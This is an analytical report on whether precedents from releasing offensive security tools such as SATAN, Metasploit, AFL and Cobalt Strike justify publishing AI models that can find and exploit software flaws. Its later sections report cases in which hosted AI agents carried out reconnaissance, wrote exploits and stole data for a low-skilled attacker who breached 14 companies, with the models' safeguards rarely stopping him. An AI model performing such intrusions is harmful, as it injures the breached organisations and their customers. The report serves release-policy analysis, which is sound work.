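# Where precedents from offensive security tool releases fail to transfer to AI models

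## Offensive security tools, AI models and the terms used to compare them

Offensive security tools are programs that people publish or sell so that others can test a computer system's defences by attacking it. Security researchers have released them since at least the mid-1990s, some free to anyone online and others only to screened customers. The releases have drawn objections because a criminal can break into someone else's network with the same program a company uses to check its own. Developers of artificial intelligence now face a similar choice over models that can find and exploit flaws in software. Advocates of open release often make an argument from precedent, which holds that publishing hacking tools helped defenders more than attackers, so publishing the models should too. Most of the terms needed to test this argument come from descriptions of how an intrusion unfolds.

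### One intrusion, from flaw to stolen data

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness that gives an attacker a way into a system. Rapid7's *Glossary*, written for users of the company's Metasploit software, includes weak passwords as well as programming errors in its definition. An exploit is a program that uses a particular vulnerability to gain access. It usually carries a payload, the code that runs once the attacker is in. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw.

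A known flaw is one that is already public, usually with a patch available. A novel flaw, or zero-day, is one that the software's maker does not know about, so it has no patch. The difference matters a lot to defenders, because they can completely close a known flaw by installing its patch.

In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a paper from the defence company Lockheed Martin, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin divide an intrusion into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. Most of these stages can be seen in the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reconstructed the breach in *Data Protection* (2018).

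Some intrusions exploit users and need no software flaw. Others rely on a software flaw that somebody has to find first. The Equifax attackers could skip that work because the US government's computer emergency team had publicly identified a vulnerability in Apache Struts on March 8, 2017. Struts is a framework for building web applications, and the vulnerability let outsiders run commands on affected machines. To find a new flaw, someone would have had to search the program's code, or feed it odd input until it failed, and then work out whether an attacker could use the failure. Tools speed up the search, but people have traditionally had to work out how a failure could be used and write the exploit.

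Reconnaissance came two days later, when unidentified individuals scanned Equifax's systems for that flaw and found it on the server behind the company's online portal for consumer disputes, according to passages of the GAO report that SecureWorld reprinted. A scanner does this with little human help. It tries each address in a range and lists the matches, but a person chooses whose addresses to scan and which matches to pursue. Equifax's staff also scanned the company's own systems, about a week after the public notice, but the scan did not identify the portal as vulnerable.

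Weaponization means joining an exploit to a payload. Hutchins and colleagues note that attackers typically use an automated tool for this. Someone still has to pick an exploit and a payload that suit the target. Delivery means getting the combined exploit and payload to the target, and exploitation is the moment the attacker's code runs. According to GAO's chronology of the Equifax breach, the attackers got into the portal in March and tested how much access they had, but stole nothing at that point.

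In the next two stages, an intruder installs software that maintains access and connects it to a machine the intruder controls. Ready-made kits handle both. The work after that is slower and more manual. Targeted malware, in the Lockheed Martin account, needs an operator with "hands on the keyboard", who looks around, reads what they find and decides where to go next.

The Equifax attackers came back on May 13 and began querying other databases from the portal. One database held unencrypted credentials, which they used to get into further internal systems. Software can send thousands of queries, but a person had to work out what those credentials could be used for. Fortune (2018) reported that the attackers made about 9,000 queries and went undetected for 76 days, in part because a system for inspecting network traffic had not worked for ten months. They reached the personal information of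 at least 145.5 million people.

In this report, expert labour means this kind of work: choosing, adapting, repairing and combining techniques against a particular target. The case also illustrates the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming visible to outsiders and users installing it. Equifax still had not installed the fix more than two months after the public notice.

### Four kinds of released tool

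Each kind of older tool automated one part of this work and left the rest to the user.

Network scanners are reconnaissance tools. Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, in April 1995. Venema's release note, *satan* (1995), lists twelve already well-known problems that the program could recognise and explains that it reported them without exploiting them. For each problem it found, SATAN provided a tutorial on how to fix it. *SUMMARY :SATAN*, from an administrators' mailing list, notes that none of the checks was difficult to do by hand. SATAN's advantage was that it could check many machines at once. Anyone could download SATAN from more than twenty public sites. Farmer and Venema also had more intrusive tools, which they chose not to release.

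The release still caused alarm. The Oakland Tribune, quoted in O'Reilly's *Protecting Networks with SATAN* (1998), likened it to mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 random addresses. The CERT Coordination Center (1995), a response team at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed that the flaws were not new but warned that an easy, widely available way to find them raised the threat to sites that had not fixed them. It also expected that others might add code to SATAN to break in.

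Metasploit, which HD Moore started in 2003, is a collection of exploits, now more than 2,000, that users can combine with a range of payloads. Each exploit module runs a set sequence of commands against one specific vulnerability. The module is a clear example of a fixed technique, meaning a procedure written into a tool that does the same thing for every user until someone rewrites it. Rapid7's *Manual Exploitation* explains that users have to choose and configure the module based on what they have learned about the target.

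Some of that choosing became automatic long ago. Metasploit Pro, the paid edition, can build an attack plan by matching open ports and other scan data to modules in the collection, according to Rapid7's *Using Exploits*. The plan can include only modules that somebody has already written. Rapid7's *Metasploit 2025 Annual Wrap-Up* counts 139 new modules and 66 contributors for that year.

Access to Metasploit has been very open. The first versions carried open-source licences. Moore and his colleagues tightened the terms for version 3.0, after companies had used the code in ways that annoyed the developers. Version 3.2 made the terms looser than they had ever been, and anyone may now copy, modify and sell the framework. Moore expected abuse by commercial rivals and accepted it (*Metasploit 3.2 BSD Licensing*, 2008).

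A fuzzer is used earlier in the sequence, before anyone knows of a flaw. It feeds a program malformed input until the program fails. Michal Zalewski's American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) starts from one or more files that the target program would normally accept. It repeatedly alters them, runs the program on each variant, and records which paths through the code the program takes. When a variant produces a new path, AFL keeps that variant and alters it further. This lets it reach parts of the program that purely random changes would rarely reach. AFL saves variants that crash the program in a separate folder.

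AFL's code is in a public repository and includes no exploits or list of flaws. The user supplies the starting files and usually has to recompile the target so that AFL can observe it. To test a library, a component that other programs call, the user must find or write a small program that passes input to it. A first full cycle can take from a couple of hours to about a week. The result is a set of crashes, and Zalewski cautions in *american fuzzy lop* that it is hard to tell whether some of them are exploitable without a lot of debugging and code analysis.

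Cobalt Strike is a kit for use after an exploit has succeeded, when testers have a foothold and want to imitate a patient, skilled intruder. According to Fortra's *Software for Adversary Simulations and Red Team Operations*, Raphael Mudge created it in 2012, and Fortra later acquired his firm. A licence includes a server through which several operators can work together and an agent called Beacon, which runs on the compromised machine and can log keystrokes, take screenshots and download files. MITRE's *Cobalt Strike* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques and software, adds that the product draws on other well-known tools, including Metasploit. The product resembles real malware by design, and Fortra states that functionally it "aspires to differ little" from what it emulates.

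For that reason it was never a free download. Fortra screens every order and trial request, considers what the customer could plausibly want the product for, and sells under US export controls. Mudge says his company once refused a trial request from a small-town police department because it could not see why the department would need the product. The follow-up email turned out to come from the department's photocopier, which someone had evidently hacked. After delivering a copy, however, the seller can see little of how it is used. Fortra's *License Authorization Files* says the software does not "phone home" except for updates. Microsoft has also observed ransomware gangs using cracked copies.

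### Models, agents and safeguards

This report concerns general-purpose AI models, which *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes as having a base of general capabilities that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training has adjusted so that the model turns input, usually text, into useful output. The same model can help draft a letter, write a program or explain why a program crashed. Venema could list SATAN's twelve checks in a release note, but a model's file contains no list of its capabilities, so a developer learns what it can do in security work mainly by trying it.

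On its own, a model only produces text, so it needs agent software to act on a computer. This software gives the model a goal and a description of the available tools, runs the commands the model produces, returns the results as new input, and repeats the cycle until the task is finished or the budget runs out. An AI agent is the model and this software together. An agent can use existing offensive security tools. For example, it can run a scanner, read the report, select an exploit and, if the exploit fails, try a modified version. Metasploit Pro also turns scan data into a plan, but it follows rules that its programmers wrote beforehand, whereas an agent's model generates each step based on the result of the previous one.

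Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, describe agents that chain the stages of an attack together. They see a precedent in IDA Pro, a program for analysing software without its source code, which opened laborious manual work to many more people. One of the agents they describe, Villager, is a security-testing tool from the Chinese company Cyberspike that uses a model from another Chinese company, DeepSeek. Having separate developers complicates any judgement about a release, because someone who publishes a model has no control over the agent software that others later build for it.

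How a developer releases a model determines what the developer can do about misuse afterwards. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls or rents, and users send it requests over the internet, so the developer can monitor what they do and close their accounts. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that it had disrupted someone using its hosted model Claude to automate intrusions and extortion. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines, where the developer can't see the requests.

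A company that hosts a model can vet its customers and keep watching them, while one that publishes the weights can do neither. Cobalt Strike falls between the two, because its seller vets the buyer but sees almost nothing afterwards.

Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful use of a model. Developers filter inputs and outputs, monitor usage, ban accounts and train models to refuse certain requests. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "defence-in-depth" for combining safeguards in training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring to limit the damage when one fails.

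Most of these layers depend on hosting. Refusal training stays in a downloaded model because it is part of the weights, but a user can leave out a filter, and there is no account to ban. The refusals may not last either. Seger and colleagues point out that users can disable the safeguards in an open model, and that those with enough skill and computing power can fine-tune it (train it further) to add capabilities the developer never tested. They also stress that the developer cannot withdraw the release.

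The precedents available to anyone deciding whether to publish a model's weights differ considerably. SATAN and Metasploit mainly covered flaws that a careful administrator could already fix. AFL could find unreported flaws, but it gave the user a crash that still took a good deal of work to use. Cobalt Strike was useful to people who already had access to a system, and its seller chose the customers. Any of these limits may explain why defenders could tolerate the releases, but the reason may also lie outside the tools, for instance in what attackers had already built for themselves. The question is therefore which features of the tools made their release tolerable, and whether a model shares them.

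## Set out the argument from past releases and check its record

In 2026 the US government temporarily blocked the launch of Mythos, a hosted Anthropic model, because it was so good at finding software flaws. Joshua Saxe, who had started the Meta team that tested how well AI models can hack, called the decision disastrous in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* (June 2026). His reasons included what had happened with earlier hacking tools.

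Saxe argues that defenders were already doing badly. When the companies he worked for tested their own security, the testers reached their objectives alarmingly often, and every organisation has a backlog of risks it hasn't had time to fix. Attackers can generally get in when they choose to, so he doubts that more novel flaws would help them much. Defenders lack labour, which models can provide. He imagines a hundred agents for every human security engineer, finding and fixing bugs and misconfigured systems. He wants as many people as possible to try building those agents, including corporate security staff, hobbyists, students and professors. Academics did the groundwork on fuzzing a generation ago, and he thinks a locked-down model would shut out their successors.

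Saxe then cites the "crypto wars" of the 1990s, when US officials tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, and similar fears about Metasploit, fuzzing and Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with a large collection of security tools. Each time, he writes, the argument that such technology benefits defenders won "because it was the correct one". He adds that he would support locking down a model if the evidence ever favored it.

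Saxe credits the basic argument to another security researcher, Chris Rohlf, whose *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) responds to a paper about an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The agent exploited 87% of 15 published flaws when given their public descriptions and 7% without them. Rohlf noticed that the agent could search the web, and he found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long. He concluded that GPT-4 was combining existing material, which is useful automation but not a new ability. The researchers had kept their prompts private, which Rohlf thought only deprived defenders of information, since people should assume that "bad actors are already in possession of similar tools". He judged the potential help to defenders to be orders of magnitude larger than the help to attackers, but he measured neither and limited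 his claim to the models of the time.

Later that year, in *AI + Cyber and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Rohlf argued that he expected defenders to gain more from automation because defence is more expensive than attack. Even patchy adoption could make many targets too costly for opportunists such as ransomware gangs to attack. This depends on how far costs fall on each side, and in an earlier post, *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024), he had accepted that automation could lower them for attackers as well.

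Versions of this reasoning are now common. Hugging Face, which distributes open models, argues in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* that openness gives defenders the same class of capability that attackers can use. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (2025) reviews 15 research prototypes that use language models to attack systems. Thirteen of the accompanying papers discussed ethics, and the main reasons they gave for the work were wider access to security testing and preparing defenders for attackers who use AI.

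Saxe argued for wide access to a hosted model, which is a weaker demand than publishing its weights because the developer can still cut off users who misuse the model. Anyone who cites Metasploit in favour of publishing weights therefore needs a further argument, for example that vetting and monitoring would turn away too many useful defenders.

### Five premises

The argument from precedent needs five premises. Saxe and Rohlf state some of them, and the comparison with tools takes the others for granted.

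Rohlf explicitly says that attackers already have equivalent tools. If he is right, publication gives them little, while defenders who lacked the tool gain a lot.

The next premise is that using the tool still takes skill, as it did with AFL and Metasploit. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that security has depended on this for more than a decade, because the scarcity of skilled labour forced attackers to choose between tailored attacks on valuable targets and generic attacks on everyone else. They think AI agents end that scarcity, but they still want defenders to build offensive AI because attackers will have it anyway. Someone can therefore favour building such systems while rejecting a premise the precedents depend on.

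The tools also mostly exposed known flaws. Fuzzing, which is on Saxe's list, is the exception.

A fourth premise is that one user can do only limited harm. An intruder who works by hand can manage only so many intrusions at a time, so the number of capable users limits the total damage.

Finally, defenders can fix the weaknesses the tool reveals by installing a patch, changing a password or switching off a service, after which the finding is useless.

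If one of these premises fails, the others can partly make up for it. AFL found novel flaws, but its users needed skill, and software makers could patch the flaws. A model that breaks one premise may still be safe to release for the same kind of reason. The danger is greater if several premises fail at once, because software makers can no longer rely on a shortage of skilled attackers while they make slow repairs.

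### A framework for deciding who gains

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a more systematic way to assess whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. The assessment leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and economic growth, so work that helps attackers more may still be worth publishing.

Their first factor on the attackers' side is counterfactual possession, meaning what attackers would have had without the publication. Attackers might discover the knowledge themselves, get it from other attackers, or wait for someone else to publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave that last possibility out of the decision, because otherwise each researcher could excuse publication by pointing to the others. They want researchers to ask what choice they would like the whole field to make. That rule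 is sensible for a field that can coordinate, but if a developer's rivals will publish regardless, it may overstate what holding back would achieve.

The other factor on this side is attackers' capacity to absorb and apply what is published. It covers whether they will read and understand the material, how much of what an attack needs is already in it, and how easily they can turn defensive knowledge to offensive use. Attackers who can use the knowledge but could not have produced it gain the most.

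Both factors apply to defenders too. A warning about an obvious danger, for instance, tells them nothing new. Three more factors determine whether defenders can do anything with what they learn:

- how many additional people will work on a solution once they hear of the problem
- whether an effective solution exists, which depends on how deep the weakness lies, whether defenders can detect the attack, and whether the attack would overwhelm any defence
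- how hard it is to spread the solution, which is easy if one company can change a website's code and difficult if millions of people have to act

Nearly all of these factors favor disclosing software flaws. A software maker can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch fully removes the flaw and reaches users through automatic updates. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw themselves, because finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery.

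In Shevlane and Dafoe's other examples, publication helps defenders less. Research that helps someone make a new virus does little for protection if nobody can develop a vaccine, as with HIV. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to abandon the master-key system, which meant replacing locks by hand worldwide. The researcher came from computer security, where publication was normal, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Nuclear research is the most lopsided case, because a centrifuge design helps a country enrich uranium but doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

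The table matches the five premises to these factors.

| Premise | Closest factor | What would defeat the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers already have equivalents | Counterfactual possession by attackers | Many attackers could use the release but could not have built or obtained its equal |
| Using the tool still takes skill | Capacity to absorb and apply | The release supplies nearly everything an attack needs |
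| It mostly exposes known flaws | Counterfactual possession on both sides | It finds flaws that neither side knew about |
| One user can do limited harm | No direct counterpart | One person can run many attacks at once |
| Defenders can repair what it reveals | People to find solutions, effective solutions, ease of spreading them | Fixes are slow or partial, or never reach users |

The match is imperfect because Shevlane and Dafoe's framework has no factor for how much one person can do, although they observe that a larger potential harm raises the stakes of disclosure in either direction. Leaving that factor out made sense for a framework about knowledge, since someone who reads a paper still has to do the work, but it is a serious omission for software that does the work itself.

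The five premises also omit what defenders would have had without the release. If a developer could give most defenders a hosted version, publishing the weights would add only the benefit to the remaining defenders and any uses that require having a copy.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that openness does less for security in AI research than in computer security. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, and nobody can patch those. This reason is weaker for a model that attacks software, which they found the easiest to repair. But publishing a model also differs from disclosing a flaw, because patching one flaw that the model found doesn't stop people from using it to find others. Seger and colleagues add that if a developer issues a safer version of an open model, malicious users have good reason to keep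 the old one.

### How the GPT-2 debate borrowed from security

The comparison between AI models and software flaws became popular before models were any good at hacking. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model, but held back the weights of its larger versions for fear that people would mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It released them in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". "Responsible disclosure" is a computer security term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public.

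Critics of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 used the same vocabulary, according to Shevlane and Dafoe. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model designed to generate fake news, and eventually published all of it. They argued that malicious actors could easily build their own, that defenders needed to study the threat, and that secrecy gave poor protection. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he accepted that they were dangerous and said the danger was a reason for openness, as in security research. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month, whereas OpenAI was taking several.

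The month makes sense for a software flaw because the maker uses it to write a patch. No patch could stop readers from believing fake news, so the comparison gave little guidance on how long OpenAI should wait, or what it should wait for. Both sides had borrowed a practice from computer security without checking whether a fix was available.

### What happens after exploit code comes out

Researchers have better evidence on individual exploits than on entire tools. They usually start from the CVE list, a public catalogue of disclosed flaws, and compare when someone published exploit code for a flaw with when sensors first detected an attack on it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) treats published code as a measure of the supply of attack technology and exploitation as a measure of its use. The two are only loosely related because attackers ignore much of the published code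 and use a good deal of unpublished code.

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) examined 192,035 flaws published up to the end of 2022 and found public exploit code for 24,133 of them, mostly on Exploit-DB, an online archive. Metasploit had modules for 1,905. Sensors had detected attempts to exploit 12,243 flaws, or 6.4% of the total, since July 2016. The researchers were building a system to predict which flaws attackers would use next. They treated published code as one predictor among 1,477 variables and did not test whether publishing it causes attacks.

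The Cyentia Institute came closer to testing that in *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* (2020), using data from Kenna Security. Kenna, which sells software that tells companies which flaws to fix first, commissioned the work. The study covered 473 flaws that were published in 2019 and that attackers had exploited. Public code came before the first detected attack in 70% of cases, presumably counting only flaws that had public code. When the code appeared before the patch, exploitation came an average of 47 days earlier. In such cases, attackers were ahead of defenders for 12 of about 15 months, compared with 9 months overall. Cyentia warned that other factors might explain the difference and set out three hypotheses to test.

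*Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) tested them with scanning records from nearly 500 organisations and almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020. The gap had grown to 98 days.

Cyentia found that the average fix took 63 days when exploit code came out before the patch and 53 days when the patch came first. This contradicts the hypothesis that releasing exploit code early helps defenders by prompting them to fix flaws sooner.

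Another possible explanation was that published code helped defenders detect attacks sooner, so attacks only appeared to begin earlier. Security products recognise an attack by its signature, a known pattern. If early code helped companies write signatures sooner, detections should jump on the day a signature goes into use. For 17% of flaws, somebody detected an attack on that first day, but fewer than 0.2% of all detections occurred then. Signatures also tended to come later when the code was published before the patch.

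That left the hypothesis that early code helps attackers. Among flaws that attackers had exploited, those with public code saw nearly 15 times as much activity as those without, across six times as many organisations. For flaws that let an attacker run commands remotely, those with public code saw nearly 30 times as much activity. Based on Cyentia's percentages, attackers had exploited about 20% of the flaws with public code, but only about 2.6% of the rest.

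These large differences are hard to reconcile with the belief that publication makes no difference to attackers, but the causal claim is weaker than Cyentia made it sound. Cyentia claimed to have ruled out every other explanation for the 98 days, but it had tested only two. It also measured exploitation from the day of the patch. A late patch makes it more likely that code will be published before it, and also makes any attack look earlier relative to the patch, even if the code had no effect. The finding of slower repairs has a similar problem. Cyentia counted repair time from the day the flaw entered the CVE list, so some of the extra ten days may have been spent waiting for a patch.

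The fifteenfold difference may also arise because researchers tend to write exploits for serious flaws in widely used software, which attackers want too. Public code also makes it easier to write a detection signature, and most sensors in this kind of research count only attacks that match one. Even a perfect count would measure attempted attacks, not successful ones. Cyentia notes that attackers often fire an exploit at organisations that don't have the software it targets.

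Mistakes in the underlying records can produce dramatic results by themselves. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes a dataset in which 2,225 of 5,620 records of exploitation, or 40%, were Exploit-DB entries, so the system had recorded the publication of code as an attack. After the correction, the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" fell from 458 to 86.

Cyentia's comparison of exploit code published before and after a patch may offer the most useful lesson for a release decision. Even on a cautious reading, publishing before the patch looks worse for defenders, and Cyentia recommended leaving more time between patch and exploit. How quickly organisations fixed flaws also depended heavily on whose software it was. They fixed half of their Google and Microsoft flaws in about 22 days, but took about 900 days to fix half of their Linux and SAP flaws. So even in the period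 the precedents come from, the premise that defenders can repair what a release reveals was true for some users and close to false for others.

### Attackers' use of public tools

There is less evidence on entire tools. In a 2020 conference talk, *The OST map*, Paul Litvak said that people had argued for years over whether publishing offensive tools was irresponsible or educational, with little research to support either view. Litvak worked at Intezer, a company that identifies malware by the code it shares with other programs. He compiled dozens of open-source attack libraries in many variations and searched a large malware database for matching code (Intezer, *Advanced Pasta Threat*, 2020). The search found borrowed code that earlier reports had missed because it was buried inside larger programs. His study covered 129 tools, and Information Security Buzz (2020) reported that their users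 ranged from low-level malware gangs to elite financial criminals and state-backed groups.

TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* reports that researchers at the security company Recorded Future found more than 10,000 servers in 2020 that attackers used to control compromised machines. The servers belonged to at least 80 malware families, of which Cobalt Strike and Metasploit were the most common. Well-known tools are easier to recognise than private ones, so the true share of these two may be smaller. A count of servers also does not measure the damage attackers did with them.

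These findings complicate the premise that attackers already have equivalents. State-backed groups can write their own tools, so publication may have given them nothing essential, but they evidently found the public versions worth using, perhaps because it saved them work or made them harder to identify. Many low-level gangs may not have been able to build anything comparable. The premise covers both groups, but a release that adds little to what state-backed groups can do may be what makes a gang's operations possible.

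### What defenders gained

Hardly anyone has measured the benefits of these releases. A criminal who uses Metasploit may leave traces that someone like Litvak can count, but a company that uses it to find and fix a weak server usually leaves no public record, and nobody can observe any break-in this prevented. The available data therefore probably makes the releases look worse than they were.

The best figures come from simulations. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 8* found that fixing flaws with public exploit code first was 11 times as effective at reducing exposure as following the industry's standard severity scores. Empirical Security's *When Headcount Doesn’t Help* describes how analysts took the real backlogs of several hundred organisations, assumed that each could close a fixed share per month, and compared ways of choosing what to fix. An organisation that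 could close only 6.6% a month did about 22 times better than random choice if it fixed flaws with public exploit code first, and about twice as well if it followed severity scores. Quadrupling its capacity raised those figures to roughly 29 and 6.

Defenders benefit from knowing which flaws have public exploits, but the simulation does not show whether they would have been better off if nobody had published the exploits. If publication draws attackers to a flaw, part of the benefit is advance notice of a danger that publication increased. The scoring also somewhat favours the result, because the simulation measured exposure with a prediction system that Jacobs and colleagues helped to develop and that uses published exploit code as an input.

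A proper test would compare similar organisations or periods with and without the release. The *Frontier AI* study attempts something like this by comparing groups of firms for Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected defenders early access to Mythos. None of the research on Metasploit, Kali Linux or Cobalt Strike described here makes such a comparison. Even a favourable result from Glasswing would support restricted access, which is not what the older tools are cited to justify.

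### Whether openness won because it was right

Saxe writes that the argument for openness won each time because it was correct. He is mostly right that it won, since Metasploit and fuzzers are freely available. But to show that it won because it was correct, he would need evidence that the releases prevented more harm than they caused. He offers none, and the studies above cannot supply it.

Openness could have won for other reasons. The people who wrote the tools could usually publish them without anyone's permission, and once SATAN was on more than twenty public sites, its opponents could no longer prevent its release. Security professionals also relied on the tools daily and had good reason to defend them. These reasons don't make openness the wrong choice, but it would have prevailed in much the same way even if the harms had been somewhat larger than the benefits.

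Saxe's own account of security makes it hard to treat the history as a vindication of open tools. He writes that attackers have had the advantage since the birth of the internet, and in a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, he estimates that cybercrime has grown by about 10% a year over the past decade. Defenders might have done even worse without open tools, but the same facts also fit the view that the tools mainly helped attackers.

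His list of cases also includes encryption, which protects the people who use it and breaks into nothing. Officials in the 1990s worried mainly about losing their ability to listen in, so encryption's victory in that dispute is weak evidence about software that attacks other people's computers. The list also omits decisions that went the other way. SATAN's developers held back their more intrusive tools, and Cobalt Strike's seller screened its customers. Both knew the technology well and thought some restrictions were worthwhile. The tools they chose to publish may have done little damage partly because they withheld others.

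Saxe is more cautious about the evidence in the interview than in his essay. He says that nobody can directly observe how ransomware gangs use AI, and that no American agency is tracking all the relevant signs. He thinks defenders have gained more from AI so far, because they have fixed tens of thousands of flaws while attackers have mostly relied on deception and known bugs. He also thinks it is reasonable to expect cybercrime to get much worse over the next few years.

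That is a judgement about what models are doing now, and it may well be right. The earlier releases add little evidence for it, because nobody established how much harm they did or prevented. They are still useful as examples of conditions under which defenders coped with published attack tools, and a developer can check whether those conditions apply to a particular model.

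## Ask whether the release supplies a technique or the expert who applies it

Public attack tools were tolerable partly because few people could use them well. A Metasploit module contains one fixed technique and leaves the expert work to its user, who has to interpret errors and decide what to try next. A capable model can do much of that work too, so a developer who publishes its weights may be releasing a substitute for the expert along with the technique.

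### One failed attempt

Suppose someone runs a Metasploit module against a company's server and it finishes without gaining access. Metasploit prints a message, which may not give the reason, and waits for the next command. The company may have installed the patch, the server may run a slightly different version from the one the module's author tested, or security software may have stopped the payload. An experienced tester knows how to check these possibilities and which to check first, and might then change a setting, rewrite part of the exploit, or give up on this flaw and look for another. A beginner may be able to do little except try other modules.

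If an agent runs the same module, the message goes back to the model as new input. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "plan–act–observe loop". The model can list likely causes of the failure, check the server's version, adapt the exploit and try again. It may guess wrong several times, which takes time and adds to the user's computing bill, but the user doesn't have to understand any of the wrong guesses.

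Some people already leave this work to the model. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, a security research group, described several users from logs they had carelessly left on their machines. One ran a bulk-mail operation and knew the email business well but much less about software. This operator often gave the model only the desired outcome and left it to diagnose faults with no more guidance than "figure out what is exactly wrong". The model usually got the system running again, but many of the faults came from its own earlier changes, and the mail failed a standard authentication check throughout the recorded period.

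The models can therefore do some of the expert's work, but they do some parts better than others. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes a similar limit in three models from 2025. On ten lab challenges based on serious real-world flaws, the agents were generally very capable when the researchers directed them to a specific task, but weaker when they had to decide for themselves what to pursue.

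### Who gains most from a release

A publication most helps attackers who can use it but could not have produced it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Less skilled attackers can't use what they read, and more skilled ones would have worked it out anyway.

The width of the zone depends on what is released. It extends upward for knowledge that only a handful of the world's best scientists could have produced, since even very able attackers would not have found it themselves. Exploit code that almost anyone can run extends the zone downward to "script kiddies", a derisive name for people who attack systems with programs they don't understand. One AI publication can contain several items with different zones. Shevlane and Dafoe expected the scientific insight to help the most able attackers, the code to help less able ones, and the trained weights to help those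 who couldn't afford to train a model.

Releasing the weights of a model that can hack extends the zone in both directions. Few attackers could train an equivalent, so the upper edge rises, at least until they can get one from somebody else. The lower edge falls because the release contains much of the skill needed to apply it. In the script-kiddie case, somebody skilled had to write the exploit first, and it worked against only one flaw. A model can write code for each target, so the lower edge falls for many kinds of attack at once. There are probably far more people just below the old lower edge than above the upper one. Most of them don't want to attack anybody, and the framework can't be used to estimate how many do.

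Bruce Schneier, one of the writers who compared agents to IDA Pro, makes a related distinction in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* (2026) between skill, which is what a person has learned, and ability, which is what that person can get done. In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier thinks this was partly bravado, but whatever they could do came from skill. Script kiddies had ability with very little skill, and their numbers grew as the tools spread. He thinks AI is now widening the gap between skill and ability much faster, although he accepts that models still work better for skilled users.

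Schneier also worries about who the newcomers will be. He writes that any doctor knows how to poison someone, but murderous doctors are rare because their long training also teaches them a moral code. People who get the ability without the training may not share that code. He offers no evidence for this explanation, and plenty of skilled hackers already work for criminal gangs and hostile governments. A good salary may restrain experts as much as their training does, but people who skip the training usually miss the salary too, so his worry holds under either explanation.

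Students may show the same gap. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examines six years of data from Carnegie Mellon University's online security competitions. It reports a 43-point difference in improvement rates between students who started before AI tools arrived and those who started after, and concludes that people can now get the right answer without building the skill. The data are observational, so changes in who entered, or why, could explain part of the difference.

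Models may affect potential victims mainly by ending the shortage of skilled attackers that Zhuo and colleagues described. In *Offense at Scale*, Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, calls this shortage "attacker scarcity". Its example is a software firm with 50 employees, which faces little risk of an expert intrusion however poor its defences. Irregular argues that a model can change this without running an entire intrusion, just by speeding up the steps that used to require a specialist, such as finding a flaw or writing an exploit. One of the company's tests requires finding a mathematical weakness in a service that checks digital signatures, then forging signatures that the service accepts. Until recently, tasks like this separated models from experts. Irregular explains why small firms might lose their protection but doesn't establish that they have, because it gives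 no figures for how much cheaper real intrusions have become.

### One man and 14 companies

The most detailed real case comes from a server whose owner discovered in 2026 that an intruder was using it to attack other organisations. The owner copied the intruder's working files before cleaning the machine and gave them to the security researchers at OALABS Research, who published their analysis that June as *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. The files contained more than 1,000 sessions with agents that ran hosted models, mostly Anthropic's Claude Code and occasionally OpenAI's Codex, and documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

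The attacker supplied little himself. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), he preferred vague instructions such as "recon this". He had copied his Claude agent from a software developer's compromised server, and he kept archived copies of other people's agents. The models looked up which services each target exposed to the internet, identified likely flaws, wrote exploit code, confirmed that it had worked and collected the data. After each successful breach, Claude drafted a report with an estimate of the stolen data's value. The models' safeguards rarely stopped him.

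He was also careless. He once asked Claude to help edit his résumé, which contained his full name, location and education. The researchers believe he is a young man living in Addis Ababa.

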